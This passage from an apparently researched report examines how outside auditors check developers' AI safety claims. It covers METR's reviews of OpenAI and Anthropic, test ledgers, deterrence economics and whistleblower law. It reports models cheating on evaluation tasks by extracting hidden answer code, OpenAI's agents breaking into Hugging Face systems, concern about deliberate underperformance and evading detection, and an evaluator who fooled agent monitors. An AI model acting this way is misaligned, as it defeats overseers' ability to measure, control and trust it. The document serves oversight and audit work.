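A revised version of the paper therefore adds a declared-scope predicate, a short statement that accompanies every record on which a conclusion depends. Certisyn's Joel Hillier had proposed it. It has three parts:

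- whether the observation that produced the record finished;
- the population from which the record came;
- what the developer or auditor excluded, with a reason for each kind of exclusion.

Ghanem and Al-Bander keep this statement separate from the grade because a record's completeness does not determine how hard it is to alter. Under their rule, a record without a declared scope supports no conclusion beyond what somebody observed, whatever its grade.

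The predicate would make the fictional developer's gap easier to find. "All our training data" is hard to test, but an auditor who reads "All documents in the main storage system on 1 March, excluding two supplier archives that arrived later" would know to ask about the archives and about anything the developer added after 1 March. However, the developer will usually write the declaration. If it doesn't mention the excluded archives, the sealed record will carry a false statement, and the seal will prove only that the developer made that statement on that date.

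### Ledgers of test runs

Commitments can also strengthen a register of test runs like the one used for drug trials. Before each run, the developer files its test plan with an outsider, along with hashes of the checkpoint and the questions, so that it can't change any of them later without being detected. The outsider gives the run the next number in a series and sets a deadline for the result. If the developer registers ten runs and shows only the result of run 7, the auditor knows that nine results are missing.

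*Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (Ning, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) presents such a procedure for claims that an AI research agent has discovered something. The claimant registers the task, model, budget and statistical analysis before starting. Each confirmatory audit uses up part of a fixed allowance for error once it starts, even if nobody finishes it.

An allowance like this would change the calculation for the fictional developer's ten tests. With its original tests, a model that still had the capability had an 89% chance of at least one clean result. If the auditor wants to keep the overall chance at 5%, it can require tests strict enough that such a model passes each one at most 0.5% of the time. Ten runs then give a chance of at most

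$$10 \times 0.005 = 0.05.$$

This limit holds even if the tests tend to fail together. An abandoned run uses up one of the ten places, so the developer can't gain an extra attempt by stopping a test that is going badly.

Ning and colleagues expect a ledger anchored by an independent body to expose missing starts. Their own audits don't test this, because they collected and replayed the records themselves and no outside authority issued a certificate. A ledger shows that a result is missing if the developer registered the run. If the developer never registered it, the run numbers have no gap, and the auditor needs some other reason to suspect that the run took place.

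Computing bills are unlikely to reveal an unregistered run, because a multiple-choice test would hardly show up in them. An internal email or slide that mentions a score missing from the ledger would be much better evidence, but the auditor has to be able to search for it. A more reliable approach is to make unregistered runs of the auditor's own test impossible. The auditor can encrypt its questions so that they open only inside an enclave that first adds an entry to the ledger. As long as the enclave is secure, the developer never has the questions in readable form. This doesn't stop the developer from running unregistered tests on its own computers with its own questions.

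## What have outside reviewers of frontier models had to take on trust?

Outside reviewers of frontier models have published several accounts of what developers gave them and what they accepted without proof. Most of these reviews concern risks other than capability removal, such as AI systems speeding up AI research or sabotaging their own developers. They are still relevant to removal claims because the reviewers had to decide how to treat statements they couldn't check. All the reviews discussed here involved METR, the non-profit that also reviewed OpenAI's gpt-oss tests, so they reflect one organisation's practice.

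### OpenAI's statements about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max

METR evaluated GPT-5 before OpenAI released it in August 2025 and asked OpenAI to complete a new "assurance checklist" about the model. According to its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), the answers made METR more confident that its measurements weren't misleading. Readers of the public report had less information than METR. Sato, apparently commenting online on METR's behalf, lists the checklist's specific language among the passages METR redacted, and adds that no redaction affected the conclusions.

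In November 2025 METR published a summary of OpenAI's answers for a later model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR was assessing whether this model, or those OpenAI might develop in the next six months, could automate AI research or keep themselves running outside human control. From the model's results on software tasks, METR estimated that it would succeed half the time at tasks that take a skilled person 2 hours 42 minutes. That result is reassuring only if the model performed at its full ability and nobody had held it back. METR therefore listed its key assumptions alongside what OpenAI had told it. The last column below lists the other evidence METR describes.

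| METR's assumption | OpenAI's statement | METR's other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Training gave the model no incentive to mislead the evaluation | OpenAI did not artificially suppress relevant capabilities or directly train the model to hide misaligned reasoning | Scores in line with earlier models; a search of 81 transcripts |
| The model is not much better than earlier ones at underperforming on purpose or tampering | Its capabilities fit the trend in training compute; OpenAI knows no particular reason why its reasoning would be harder to monitor | The same scores and transcripts |
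| METR's results match what OpenAI's researchers know | OpenAI knows of no evidence that directly contradicts them, and shared any technique known to improve performance drastically | A trial of OpenAI's own agent software, which did worse than METR's |
| The model has no unexpectedly easy way to sabotage safety work at OpenAI | OpenAI does not rely on it for critical safety functions, and humans oversee its security-critical work | None described |
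| The assumptions behind METR's forecast are reasonable | Confidential information | METR's record of past progress |

METR assumed that OpenAI's statements were true and says, "We have not independently verified these statements." The part of METR's conclusion that depends on them therefore has to be taken on trust.

The statement about suppression is the closest to a removal claim, but METR needed it to know that nobody had secretly lowered the ability it was measuring. An auditor of a removal claim expects the ability to be low, so it would instead have to ask whether the developer had only hidden the capability, or had treated the audited copy differently from the product.

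A developer's false statement about suppression would be easier to discover for software than for biology. Programmers use coding models every day and would soon notice if the released version were much better than METR's measurements implied. Few customers ask for help with hazardous biology, and anyone who got it would be unlikely to report it. Reviewers therefore have to take more on trust when a developer's statement concerns a capability that the public rarely tests.

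METR could partly test whether the model was underperforming on purpose, because it could read the reasoning that the model wrote out while working. Staff read 30 transcripts themselves and used another AI model to search 51 more. They found no sign of deliberate underperformance. In earlier tests, that kind of search had caught 79% of planted examples. If the staff missed nothing and the transcripts were a random sample, the rule of three gives an upper limit of

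$$\frac{3}{30 + 0.79 \times 51} \approx 4\%$$

for the share of transcripts with such reasoning. But the transcripts were not a random sample, and the search could find only what the model wrote down. If OpenAI had trained the model to keep such thoughts out of its reasoning, a clean search would mean little. METR relied on OpenAI's statement that it had applied no direct training pressure of that kind, so even this independent test depended on a representation.

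The schedule left little room for more checks. OpenAI supplied an early checkpoint on 4 November and another on the 7th. It answered the most critical checklist questions on the 10th and confirmed on the 11th that the second checkpoint was the final one. On the 12th it warned METR that a bug might have affected that checkpoint and that METR should ideally repeat its tests. METR sent OpenAI a draft report on the 14th. METR says its published results for the final model date from after the warning. The warning counts in OpenAI's favour, but it also shows how much METR depended on OpenAI to disclose such problems.

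METR was able to handle the confidential information in its forecast more carefully than most of the other statements. It had to guess how long before release OpenAI might have had an equally capable model, and it settled on a figure of 60 days. It did this before OpenAI told it anything on the subject. With that guess, its worst case for April 2026 was a model that succeeds half the time at tasks of about 13 hours. It then adopted a more cautious limit of 20 hours, which it says the confidential information supports. Readers can't check that information, but they know it didn't influence the original guess.

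### An answer that Anthropic had to correct

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) assesses Anthropic's own argument that two of its models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, posed very little risk of sabotage. METR did not run a full evaluation of the models. Anthropic gave it the unredacted report, a draft review by an internal team, sample data from earlier tests and written answers to questions. METR agreed that the risk was low, though it thought parts of the argument were overconfident.

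METR asked Anthropic to confirm ten assumptions, which it printed in full in an appendix. The first, which also matters for removal claims, was that no training or modification had aimed at "silently reducing" a capability related to Anthropic's thresholds for autonomy and AI research. The wording also covers any change that would predictably have this effect, so a developer could not answer yes merely because it had meant to do something else. METR was not allowed to publish the answers, or even which assumptions Anthropic confirmed. The Codex-Max evaluation, by contrast, lets readers see roughly what OpenAI said.

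Anthropic first said in its checklist answers that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure matters because a model penalised for writing down bad intentions may learn to leave them out. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Nothing in METR's account suggests dishonesty, but Anthropic had not checked enough before answering. METR asked for more detail on only five topics, so not all the other checklist answers got the same scrutiny.

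METR also tried to check the answers with employees who hadn't seen them. Anthropic advertised internally for volunteers who knew the subject, and METR could contact them and other employees privately. By the time it published, METR had interviewed only one employee, whose account contained no substantial inconsistencies with Anthropic's answers. One interview is a weak test, since few people at a large developer know about every stage of training, but the method could be valuable for checking a claim that a capability was removed. An engineer who had added a late batch of biology papers might mention the papers without knowing that the company's official list omitted them.

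Another question was whether any employee had blown the whistle about the risk report or the documents it relied on. Anthropic replied that its whistleblowing policies applied to the report, and that it had received no reports of noncompliance with its safety policy related to sabotage risks or safeguards. This answer is useful but narrower than the question, because a complaint about something else in those documents might not count. It also came from the organisation that employees would be complaining about, and it can't cover concerns that staff kept to themselves or took elsewhere.

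Anthropic's redactions included technical details of how it filters training data, how it trains models, and how its models differ between generations. METR, which had the unredacted text, judged the redactions reasonable because publishing the details would have helped competitors or made misuse easier. It also confirmed that Anthropic had marked each redaction in the public version. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic added a public summary of some redacted information about how much more capable its newer models were.

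Readers of a report about sabotage could do without the details of the filter, but redacting them from a report about removal would hide the main evidence, and the auditor would have to tell readers what it had checked in the redacted material. METR suggested that Anthropic try removing discussions of scheming strategies from its training data, or erasing them afterwards, to make sabotage harder. If Anthropic did so and relied on the result, a later review of sabotage risk would also have to examine a removal claim.

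### A review that disagreed with the evidence

A reviewer that depends on a developer's documents can still reject the developer's argument. In May 2026, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report did not adequately support its claim that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable model, automating research. Anthropic's main evidence for the claim was an internal survey of 16 employees.

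The survey's most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The most sceptical answer employees could choose was "Unlikely", which Anthropic defined as a chance below 50%. An employee who thought the chance was 1% would have given the same answer as one who thought it was 45%. Even if all 16 answers had been "Unlikely", they would not have shown that the risk was very low.

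Five employees initially gave a different answer. Anthropic contacted them to clarify their answers, then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. Following up only on unwelcome answers is a form of selection, even if every conversation is fair, because it gives respondents a chance to revise their estimates only downward. METR received only summaries of these conversations, but saw no reason to think that Anthropic had applied strong pressure.

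Anthropic's own correspondence also showed that one of the five had never directly answered the question, so Anthropic had counted a missing response as a negative one. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), an updated version that accounts for expected corrections, drops this objection because METR expected Anthropic to make the missing answer clear, but it still finds the evidence inadequate. METR recommends that readers use the original version, which assesses what Anthropic actually published.

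METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests of the model and on the absence of credible reports that the model had automated any important field of research after months of public use. An auditor checking a claim that a capability was removed would usually have less evidence from public use, especially if it had to report before release.

The review is good evidence that access to a developer's records can lead to real dissent. METR found the miscount because Anthropic gave it the survey questions and an account of the follow-ups. But METR was disputing how Anthropic had interpreted and presented evidence that it disclosed. If Anthropic had run a second survey and not mentioned it, METR could not have objected to it in the same way.

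Readers also need to know which version of a document a reviewer assessed. METR (2026) published two reviews of Anthropic's sabotage report on Opus 4.6 in March, one of the version dated 11 February and one of a version it received on 3 March, because METR expected the public text to change. If a developer revises its list of training data during an audit of a removal claim, the auditor could likewise review each version separately, so that readers can see what the developer corrected and when.

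These reviews left out chemical and biological weapons, the subject closest to most removal claims. METR did not assess the February report's sections on these weapons, and says it lacks the relevant expertise. Anthropic's August 2026 report covers misalignment, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons, according to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026). METR's list of publications shows reviews of the first two, dated 20 October and 5 November 2026. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects some of Anthropic's directors, may also request an outside review, but had not done so for the August report when thezvi (2026) commented on it in *Anthropic Risk Report*. A favourable METR review of one part of such a report does not support a statement about biology in another part.

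### When the outsider's own measurement fails

METR received more from OpenAI for its June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol than it had for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. OpenAI supplied the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version, the model's raw reasoning and a guide to its agent software. It also updated its answers to a questionnaire from a pilot exercise. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes that exercise, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test their most capable internal models.

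A railfree version presumably has fewer safeguards than the product, so an auditor checking a removal claim would ask for that kind of version. METR used both versions through an online interface, so it still had to trust OpenAI about which weights produced the responses.

The extra access didn't produce a measurement that METR considers robust, because the model often cheated on the tasks, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. When METR counted cheating as failure, it estimated that the model could do tasks of about 11 hours half the time. The estimate rose to 71 hours when METR discarded those attempts, with a 95% confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, and to more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes.

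METR fell back on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI progress. From these it concluded that the model was not far beyond the state of the art and would not enable fully automated AI research. That conclusion may well be right, but METR gave OpenAI's evidence more weight because its own had failed. The same could happen with a proxy test for hazardous knowledge. If an auditor finds a fault in its own questions, perhaps that the model can guess answers from their length, it will be tempted to rely on the developer's scores instead. The auditor's report should then give a lower level of assurance, even if the conclusion stays the same.

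OpenAI also told METR about incidents in which the model had misbehaved inside the company. METR found this reassuring because it suggested that OpenAI could detect serious problems and was willing to share them. But the reports cover only what OpenAI noticed and chose to pass on. METR warns that fewer visible problems in future models could be a bad sign if the models had learned to avoid detection. It says a traditional evaluation before release can't settle whether they had, because that requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

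### Evidence that OpenAI selected, then widened

In August 2026, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt examined an incident in which OpenAI's agents had broken into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), describes their terms of access in unusual detail. Two of them worked for METR, and the third was on contract from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days on OpenAI's premises and spoke in some depth with nine of its researchers.

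OpenAI set the range of dates, and both sides agreed on seven questions. The team could request data but could not search OpenAI's systems itself or query the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had also closed off to its own researchers. METR recommends broader access for a thorough investigation, including running every model involved and trying to reproduce the behaviour, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

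OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had chosen by searching for signs of particular steps in the break-in. After the team noted the limits of this selection, OpenAI invited the team back and provided 1,196 transcripts found with a simpler, broader search. Some transcripts were in both sets, so the total was about 1,300.

The team then ran a completeness test much like those financial auditors use. It had a separate copy of messages the agents had exchanged, so it drew 100 at random and looked for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. From this, Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents in their transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant messages. They also found that many transcripts lacked some of the agent's activity, and estimated that the transcripts covered a bit over 90% of the activity.

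The test was possible because two sets of records described the same events. The test still depended on OpenAI for the messages, and the agents had also communicated in places that the copy didn't include. OpenAI estimated that the copy held at least 95% of the messages sent through the system in question. That figure was consistent with the team's understanding, but the team did not investigate it carefully.

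A few missing percent were probably tolerable for the incident report, but they would not be for a removal claim. Even if all 100 documents in a random sample appeared on the fictional developer's list, up to about 3% of the documents could be missing from it. That is 12 million out of 400 million, when the developer's claim allows only 4,000 hazardous ones.

### Who approves the published text

METR also needed developers' permission to use non-public information in its reviews. The terms varied, and METR reports that what happened in practice did too.

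| Review | What the developer could do | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol | Block conclusions that depended on non-public information | METR made no changes to conclusions or tone |
| Anthropic's sabotage report, October 2025 | Review the text before publication | Anthropic made no changes |
| Anthropic's section on automated research, May 2026 | Redact sensitive information or veto the whole review | No redactions; METR published its criticism |
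| Hugging Face incident, August 2026 | Redact any non-public information | Some redactions, and edits after OpenAI's feedback |

METR warns against treating either OpenAI evaluation as robust formal oversight. It had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential material, but OpenAI had a legal right to do more than that. *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, backlist's repost of METR's own summary, says that participants in the pilot exercise with four companies could decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed but had no editorial control. This is a better arrangement, although a company could still weaken a criticism by keeping the evidence for it private.

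Anthropic's veto in 2026 looks like the most severe restriction in the table, but Anthropic let METR say publicly, throughout the process, that it was reviewing the report. This was an important safeguard because readers would have had grounds to ask why if METR had announced the review and then published nothing. Without such permission, a developer could commission several reviews and let only the favourable ones appear, and outsiders wouldn't know how many there had been. METR says it wants future publication checks to cover redactions only.

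Developers have good reasons for some of these limits. METR calls it very reasonable for a company to check a report for trade secrets, and says companies can share technical details more freely if they know the reviewer won't pass them on. An unrestricted report on a biological removal claim could also disclose hazardous text or explain what the filter misses. A developer would also be right to worry about the security of a training corpus or unfiltered model sent to an outside organisation. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and had later probed its public-facing systems, though it believes they reached no sensitive information.

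These reasons justify restricting where an auditor works, what it may copy and which details it may publish, but not controlling its conclusions. The incident report opens with a short statement that, except where noted in the text, OpenAI redacted nothing important to the conclusions. Readers still have to trust the reviewers on this point, but the reviewers saw the redacted material and have less reason than the developer to play it down.

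Reviewers have some reason to be gentle. METR takes no payment for this work, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, but it accepts model access and computing credits, and Wijk and colleagues used about $400,000 worth in their six days. They say that concern about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future affected their judgement calls during drafting and redaction. After OpenAI commented, they changed the text's structure, emphasis and tone in places, but they stand by their substantive conclusions. Because they disclose all this, readers can take the pressure on them into account.

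### Reviewers who work inside the company

An embedded evaluator is an outsider who works inside a developer for a time with access to its internal systems. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes an early example, in which a METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that watches its AI agents for severe misbehaviour. The researcher played a misbehaving agent and disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. METR's list of publications describes a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, published in October 2026, in which a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee found several new weaknesses.

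Neither exercise was about training data, but this kind of access would help outsiders check the hardest part of a removal claim. An evaluator who can open the storage system and training-run records can trace them to the developer's list without relying on the developer to select them. The evaluator can also follow up on a surprising file name or an engineer's remark the same day, before anyone has prepared an answer.

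The value of embedding an evaluator at a developer depends on what the evaluator is allowed to examine. The researcher embedded at Anthropic tested only a subset of the company's monitoring and security systems. An evaluator given a similar assignment to check a removal claim might get excellent access to the main corpus but none to the team that handles late training. Permission to search beyond the assigned systems would therefore matter more than a longer stay.

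## What gives weight to a statement that no outsider can check?

Even an on-site evaluator has to accept some statements without proof. If the fictional developer says that no text outside its list went into training, no test can confirm it. The statement can still be evidence, depending on how likely the developer would be to make it if it were false. Suppose every developer with a complete list would sign such a statement. If 90% of developers with an incomplete list would sign too, the likelihood ratio is 1/0.9, or about 1.1, and an auditor who started out 50% confident that the list was complete should move to about 53%. If only 20% of them would sign, the ratio is 5 and the auditor should move to about 83%.

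A developer that signs a false statement can be lying or mistaken, and the threat of a penalty mainly deters lying.

### When a lie costs more than it gains

The economist Gary Becker argued in 1968 that people decide whether to break a rule much as they make other decisions, by comparing the likely costs with the benefits. A developer that thinks this way will not lie if

$$pF > G,$$

where *p* is the chance that the lie comes out, *F* is the penalty if it does, and *G* is the gain from lying.

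Suppose the fictional developer has annual revenue of $20 billion, knows that its list is incomplete, and would gain $50 million by launching now instead of retraining the model first. If the penalty is 3% of revenue, or $600 million, lying loses money on average once the chance of exposure is above 50/600, or about 8.3%.

| Chance of exposure | Expected cost of a $600 million penalty | Expected cost of a $6 billion penalty |
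|---|---|---|
| 50% | $300 million | $3 billion |
| 10% | $60 million | $600 million |
| 1% | $6 million | $60 million |
| 0.1% | $0.6 million | $6 million |

At a 1% chance of exposure, the developer could still expect a large net gain from lying under the smaller penalty. The larger penalty, almost a third of its yearly revenue, would only just deter it. At a 0.1% chance, neither penalty would deter it. Doubling the chance of exposure has the same effect in the formula as doubling the penalty, but a penalty can't usefully exceed what the company can pay, and executives may treat a very small chance as zero.

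A developer caught lying may be fined, but it may also lose customers and staff, and regulators may stop believing its other statements. All of these penalties depend on the lie being exposed, so an auditor should ask how a particular lie would come out. Nobody outside the company would notice 4,000 extra documents in a training corpus, so exposure would probably have to come from someone who knew about them.

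If *k* people know, and each independently has a chance *q* of revealing it, the chance that at least one does is

$$p = 1 - (1-q)^k.$$

Five people are enough to raise *p* above the 8.3% that deters the developer if *q* is 2%, and two are enough if *q* is 5%. But colleagues influence one another, and a team that has agreed to keep quiet may behave more like one person than five. Disclosure is even harder to rely on when an engineer adds a folder alone and tells nobody.

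### Making a person sign

The condition also has to hold for the person who decides whether to lie. Suppose an executive owns 0.1% of the fictional developer and will receive a $2 million bonus if the launch is on time. A $600 million fine would cost the executive about $600,000 through those shares. Even if exposure were certain, the fine might not deter the executive, unless they also expected to lose their job.

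Congress addressed this problem in finance with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of July 2002, passed after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. One of its main provisions, *§ 7241* of the U.S. Code, requires a listed company's chief executive and chief financial officer to certify that they have reviewed each annual and quarterly report and that, to their knowledge, it contains no untrue statement of a material fact and no misleading omission.

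An officer who knows very little could honestly sign that. The officers must therefore also certify that they have designed internal controls to bring important information to them and evaluated those controls within the previous 90 days. They must have told the auditors about significant weaknesses in the controls and disclosed any fraud, however small, by managers or by employees with a significant role in the controls.

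A separate certificate, under another part of the U.S. Code, carries criminal penalties. An officer who signs it knowing that the report doesn't meet the requirements faces a fine of up to $1 million and up to 10 years in prison. The limits rise to $5 million and 20 years if the officer does so wilfully. The Act also reduces the gain from lying. If misconduct forces a company to restate its accounts, the two officers must repay any bonuses they received and any profits they made from selling its shares in the 12 months after it first published the wrong figures.

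A separate American rule, Rule 13b2-2, has prohibited directors and officers from making materially false statements to auditors since 1979. *Improper Influence on Conduct of Audits* (2003), from the US stock-market regulator, the SEC, extended the rule from June 2003 to anyone acting under a director's or officer's direction. That can include a customer or supplier who sends the auditor a false confirmation. The extended rule also covers failed attempts, and it applies to a person who "should have known" that the accounts could become misleading, so carelessness can be enough. The SEC says it does not intend to punish honest and reasonable mistakes.

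These rules protect audits of financial statements, so an executive who lied to an auditor checking whether a hazardous capability had been removed would not break Rule 13b2-2 by that lie alone.

### What a false statement costs an AI developer

California passed the first American law on the safety of frontier models, the most capable AI models. The governor signed it on 29 September 2025, effective 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The law, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, prohibits developers of these models from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. Catastrophic risk includes a model giving expert-level help with a biological weapon that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people.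 Falsely claiming to have removed such a capability could therefore break the law. The ban isn't confined to published statements, so it appears to cover what a developer tells an auditor in private.

A developer would have several defences. The ban exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. The definition of catastrophic risk also excludes information publicly available in much the same form from a source other than an AI model. A developer whose filter missed public web pages might therefore argue that what the model learned from them falls outside the law. But a false description of the filter could still mislead people about how the developer manages risk.

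New York's RAISE Act has nearly the same ban and the same good-faith exception. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the governor signed the act in December 2025 and an amendment to it in March 2026. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

Fines can be much larger in the European Union. *Article 101* of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission fine the provider of a general-purpose model for supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, intentionally or through negligence. A list of training data that leaves something out would count as incomplete. The article appears to concern information given to the Commission, so a lie told only to a private auditor would probably fall outside it.

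| Rule | Who is liable | What it excuses | Maximum penalty | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarbanes-Oxley's criminal certificate | The officer who signs | Anything the officer did not know was wrong | $1 million and 10 years; $5 million and 20 years if wilful | 2002 |
| California's SB 53 | Large frontier developer | Statements made in good faith and reasonable at the time | $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 |
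| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developer | The same | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 101 | Provider of a general-purpose model | Errors that are neither intentional nor negligent | 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | 2 August 2026, by the Act's original timetable |

California and New York define a large developer as one with yearly revenue above $500 million. Smaller frontier developers are subject to the ban on false statements about catastrophic risk, but the penalty clauses don't mention them.

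The American fines are negligible for the fictional developer. A $1 million fine is 0.005% of its revenue and would not outweigh a $50 million gain even if exposure were certain. The state would have to prove at least 50 separate violations for the fines to match the gain. An analysis for the California Legislature records a cut in the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes a similar change in New York, where the original maximums were ten times the present ones: $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for each later one. The original amounts would not have been enough in this example either, so the laws would have to deter the developer mainly through the publicity of a court case.

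A reader commenting on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* objects that the law's ban on false statements about catastrophic risk gives companies a reason to avoid discussing the subject at all. The objection has merit, because a developer can't be fined for a removal claim it never made. SB 53 partly addresses this by requiring large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments, but those summaries need not mention what was in the training data. An auditor can do more by asking the developer a direct question and recording whether it answered.

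### Protecting people who speak up

SB 53 also makes exposure more likely by protecting some employees. A frontier developer may not punish a "covered employee" for reporting a breach of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or use a contract to prevent such a report. If an employee shows that such a report contributed to a dismissal, the developer has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who reports through it.

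SB 53's whistleblower protection covers fewer people than an auditor of training data would want. It applies to employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who loads text into a training run may not qualify, though California's general whistleblower law also protects employees who report breaches of the law. The legislature removed contractors from the bill's protection before passing it. New York's amended act, in the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), has no whistleblower section.

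SB 53 protects an employee's report only if it goes to the state's attorney general, federal authorities, the employee's superiors, or colleagues with authority to deal with the problem. It does not protect reports to outside auditors. An auditor should therefore ask the developer to promise in writing, before interviews begin, that employees may speak freely to the auditor and that no confidentiality agreement prevents them from doing so.

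### Did certificates and whistleblowers change conduct?

The evidence on certification comes from finance and is mixed. Managers can improve reported profits by choosing favourable accounting estimates or by changing the business itself, for example by cutting research or offering discounts to bring sales forward. Cohen, Dey and Lys (2008), in *Real and Accrual-Based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Periods*, found that the first method became less common after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the second more common. Congress changed many rules at once, just after several scandals, so the study can't isolate the effect of the certificates. But it suggests that companies under pressure may switch to a method that is harder to challenge. An AI developer that faced penalties for false statements could likewise make only true ones and choose its evidence more carefully.

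Whistleblowing has a clearer effect on whether fraud is exposed. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Dyck, Morse and Zingales examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees revealed 17% of them, more than auditors or the SEC did. In health care, where people who expose fraud against the government can often claim a share of the money recovered, employees revealed 41% of the cases, compared with 14% in other industries. SB 53 offers no such reward. In 82% of the cases with a named employee, that person reported being dismissed, leaving under pressure or having their duties significantly changed after speaking up.

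Whistleblowing also seems to affect what companies do next. *The Deterrent Effect of Employee Whistleblowing on Firms' Financial Misreporting and Tax Aggressiveness* (Wilde, 2017) found that companies facing whistleblower allegations became less likely to misreport their accounts than similar companies, for at least two years. Those companies knew people were watching them, so the result doesn't show that legal protection alone would have the same effect.

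### A precise statement from the person who knows

An auditor can also raise the chance of exposure through the wording of the statement. "We filtered hazardous content from our training data" is nearly impossible to disprove, because any filter that removed anything would make it true. The auditor could ask the engineer in charge of the data to sign something like this instead:

> Between 3 March and 20 June, the training program read text only from the three storage folders listed below. I approved every addition to them. I compared the program's access log with the list on 21 June and found no differences.

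A single email about a fourth folder would contradict the statement. The dates show which stages of training it covers and prevent the developer from later applying it to a newer model. The last sentence makes it harder to claim an honest mistake, since an engineer who never made the comparison could hardly have believed that they had.

A chief executive's signature puts a more powerful person at risk, but the chief executive probably knows nothing about the folders. The auditor should ask for signed statements from both the chief executive and the person who was responsible for the data. The chief executive's statement should confirm who that person was and that nobody discouraged them from answering fully. Financial auditors don't accept even a signed letter as sufficient evidence on its own, and an auditor of an AI developer shouldn't either.

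### Honest mistakes at OpenAI and Anthropic

If a person believes a false statement they make, others have no lie to expose and the person has no reason to fear a penalty for lying. OpenAI had a policy against scoring its models' written reasoning, called chain of thought (CoT), during reinforcement learning. METR had asked about this kind of training pressure in its reviews. In May 2026, OpenAI disclosed in *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* that it had accidentally broken this policy. The affected models, which it had already released, were GPT-5.4 Thinking, the Instant models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4 and two smaller models.

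OpenAI says it discovered the error with "a new automated system". The company's analyses found no clear sign that the models' reasoning had become less useful for detecting misbehaviour, though it couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees with that analysis. In the assurance checklist, OpenAI had given METR assurances about the training of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and it did not list that model as affected.

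Well-informed outsiders had not noticed OpenAI's error. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT*, which appears to predate OpenAI's disclosure, criticises Anthropic for the same kind of error and praises OpenAI for apparently avoiding it. Anthropic had reported that a technical fault exposed the reasoning in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. The fault had also affected two earlier models and gone unnoticed for a long time. A separate error in one of those models affected fewer than 1 in 10,000 episodes.

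Routine checks could probably have caught the larger fault. If someone had inspected 100 random episodes and knew what to look for, the chance of seeing at least one affected episode would have been

$$1 - 0.92^{100} \approx 99.98\%.$$

For the smaller error, the chance would have been at most about 1%. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT* therefore also suggests an automated test that changes only the written reasoning in an episode and checks whether the score changes. Its guess is that setting up a process to catch most such faults before training would have taken a couple of person-weeks. For a removal claim, the equivalent would be software that checks every file the training program opens against the approved list.

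Penalties cannot replace such checks. Suppose an auditor is 70% confident that the fictional developer's list is complete, and 70% of developers with incomplete lists don't know their lists are incomplete. Even if the law deterred every liar, the unaware developers would still sign, so the likelihood ratio would be only 1/0.7, or about 1.4. A signed statement would raise the auditor's confidence from 70% to 77%. If better checks reduced the share of unaware developers to 10%, the same statement would raise it from 70% to 96%.

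Penalties for negligence can encourage a developer to make those checks, but a developer that expects punishment for whatever it finds may prefer not to look. The good-faith exceptions in California and New York reduce that risk because they can protect a developer that made the original mistake in good faith, though they would hardly protect one that repeated the statement after finding the error. An auditor should therefore ask how the signatory checked the statement and what errors the same check has found before. A check that has caught a real mistake, as OpenAI's did, deserves more confidence than one that has never found anything, because the second may not work.

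## How should a verification report state what it took on trust?

The fictional developer's auditor ends up with document samples, test scores, sealed records and signed statements, some of which are much stronger evidence than others. Most readers will see only the auditor's summary of one or two sentences. Financial auditors and nuclear inspectors have faced this problem for decades, and both use standard wording that changes when they couldn't get the evidence they needed.

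### What a financial auditor may write

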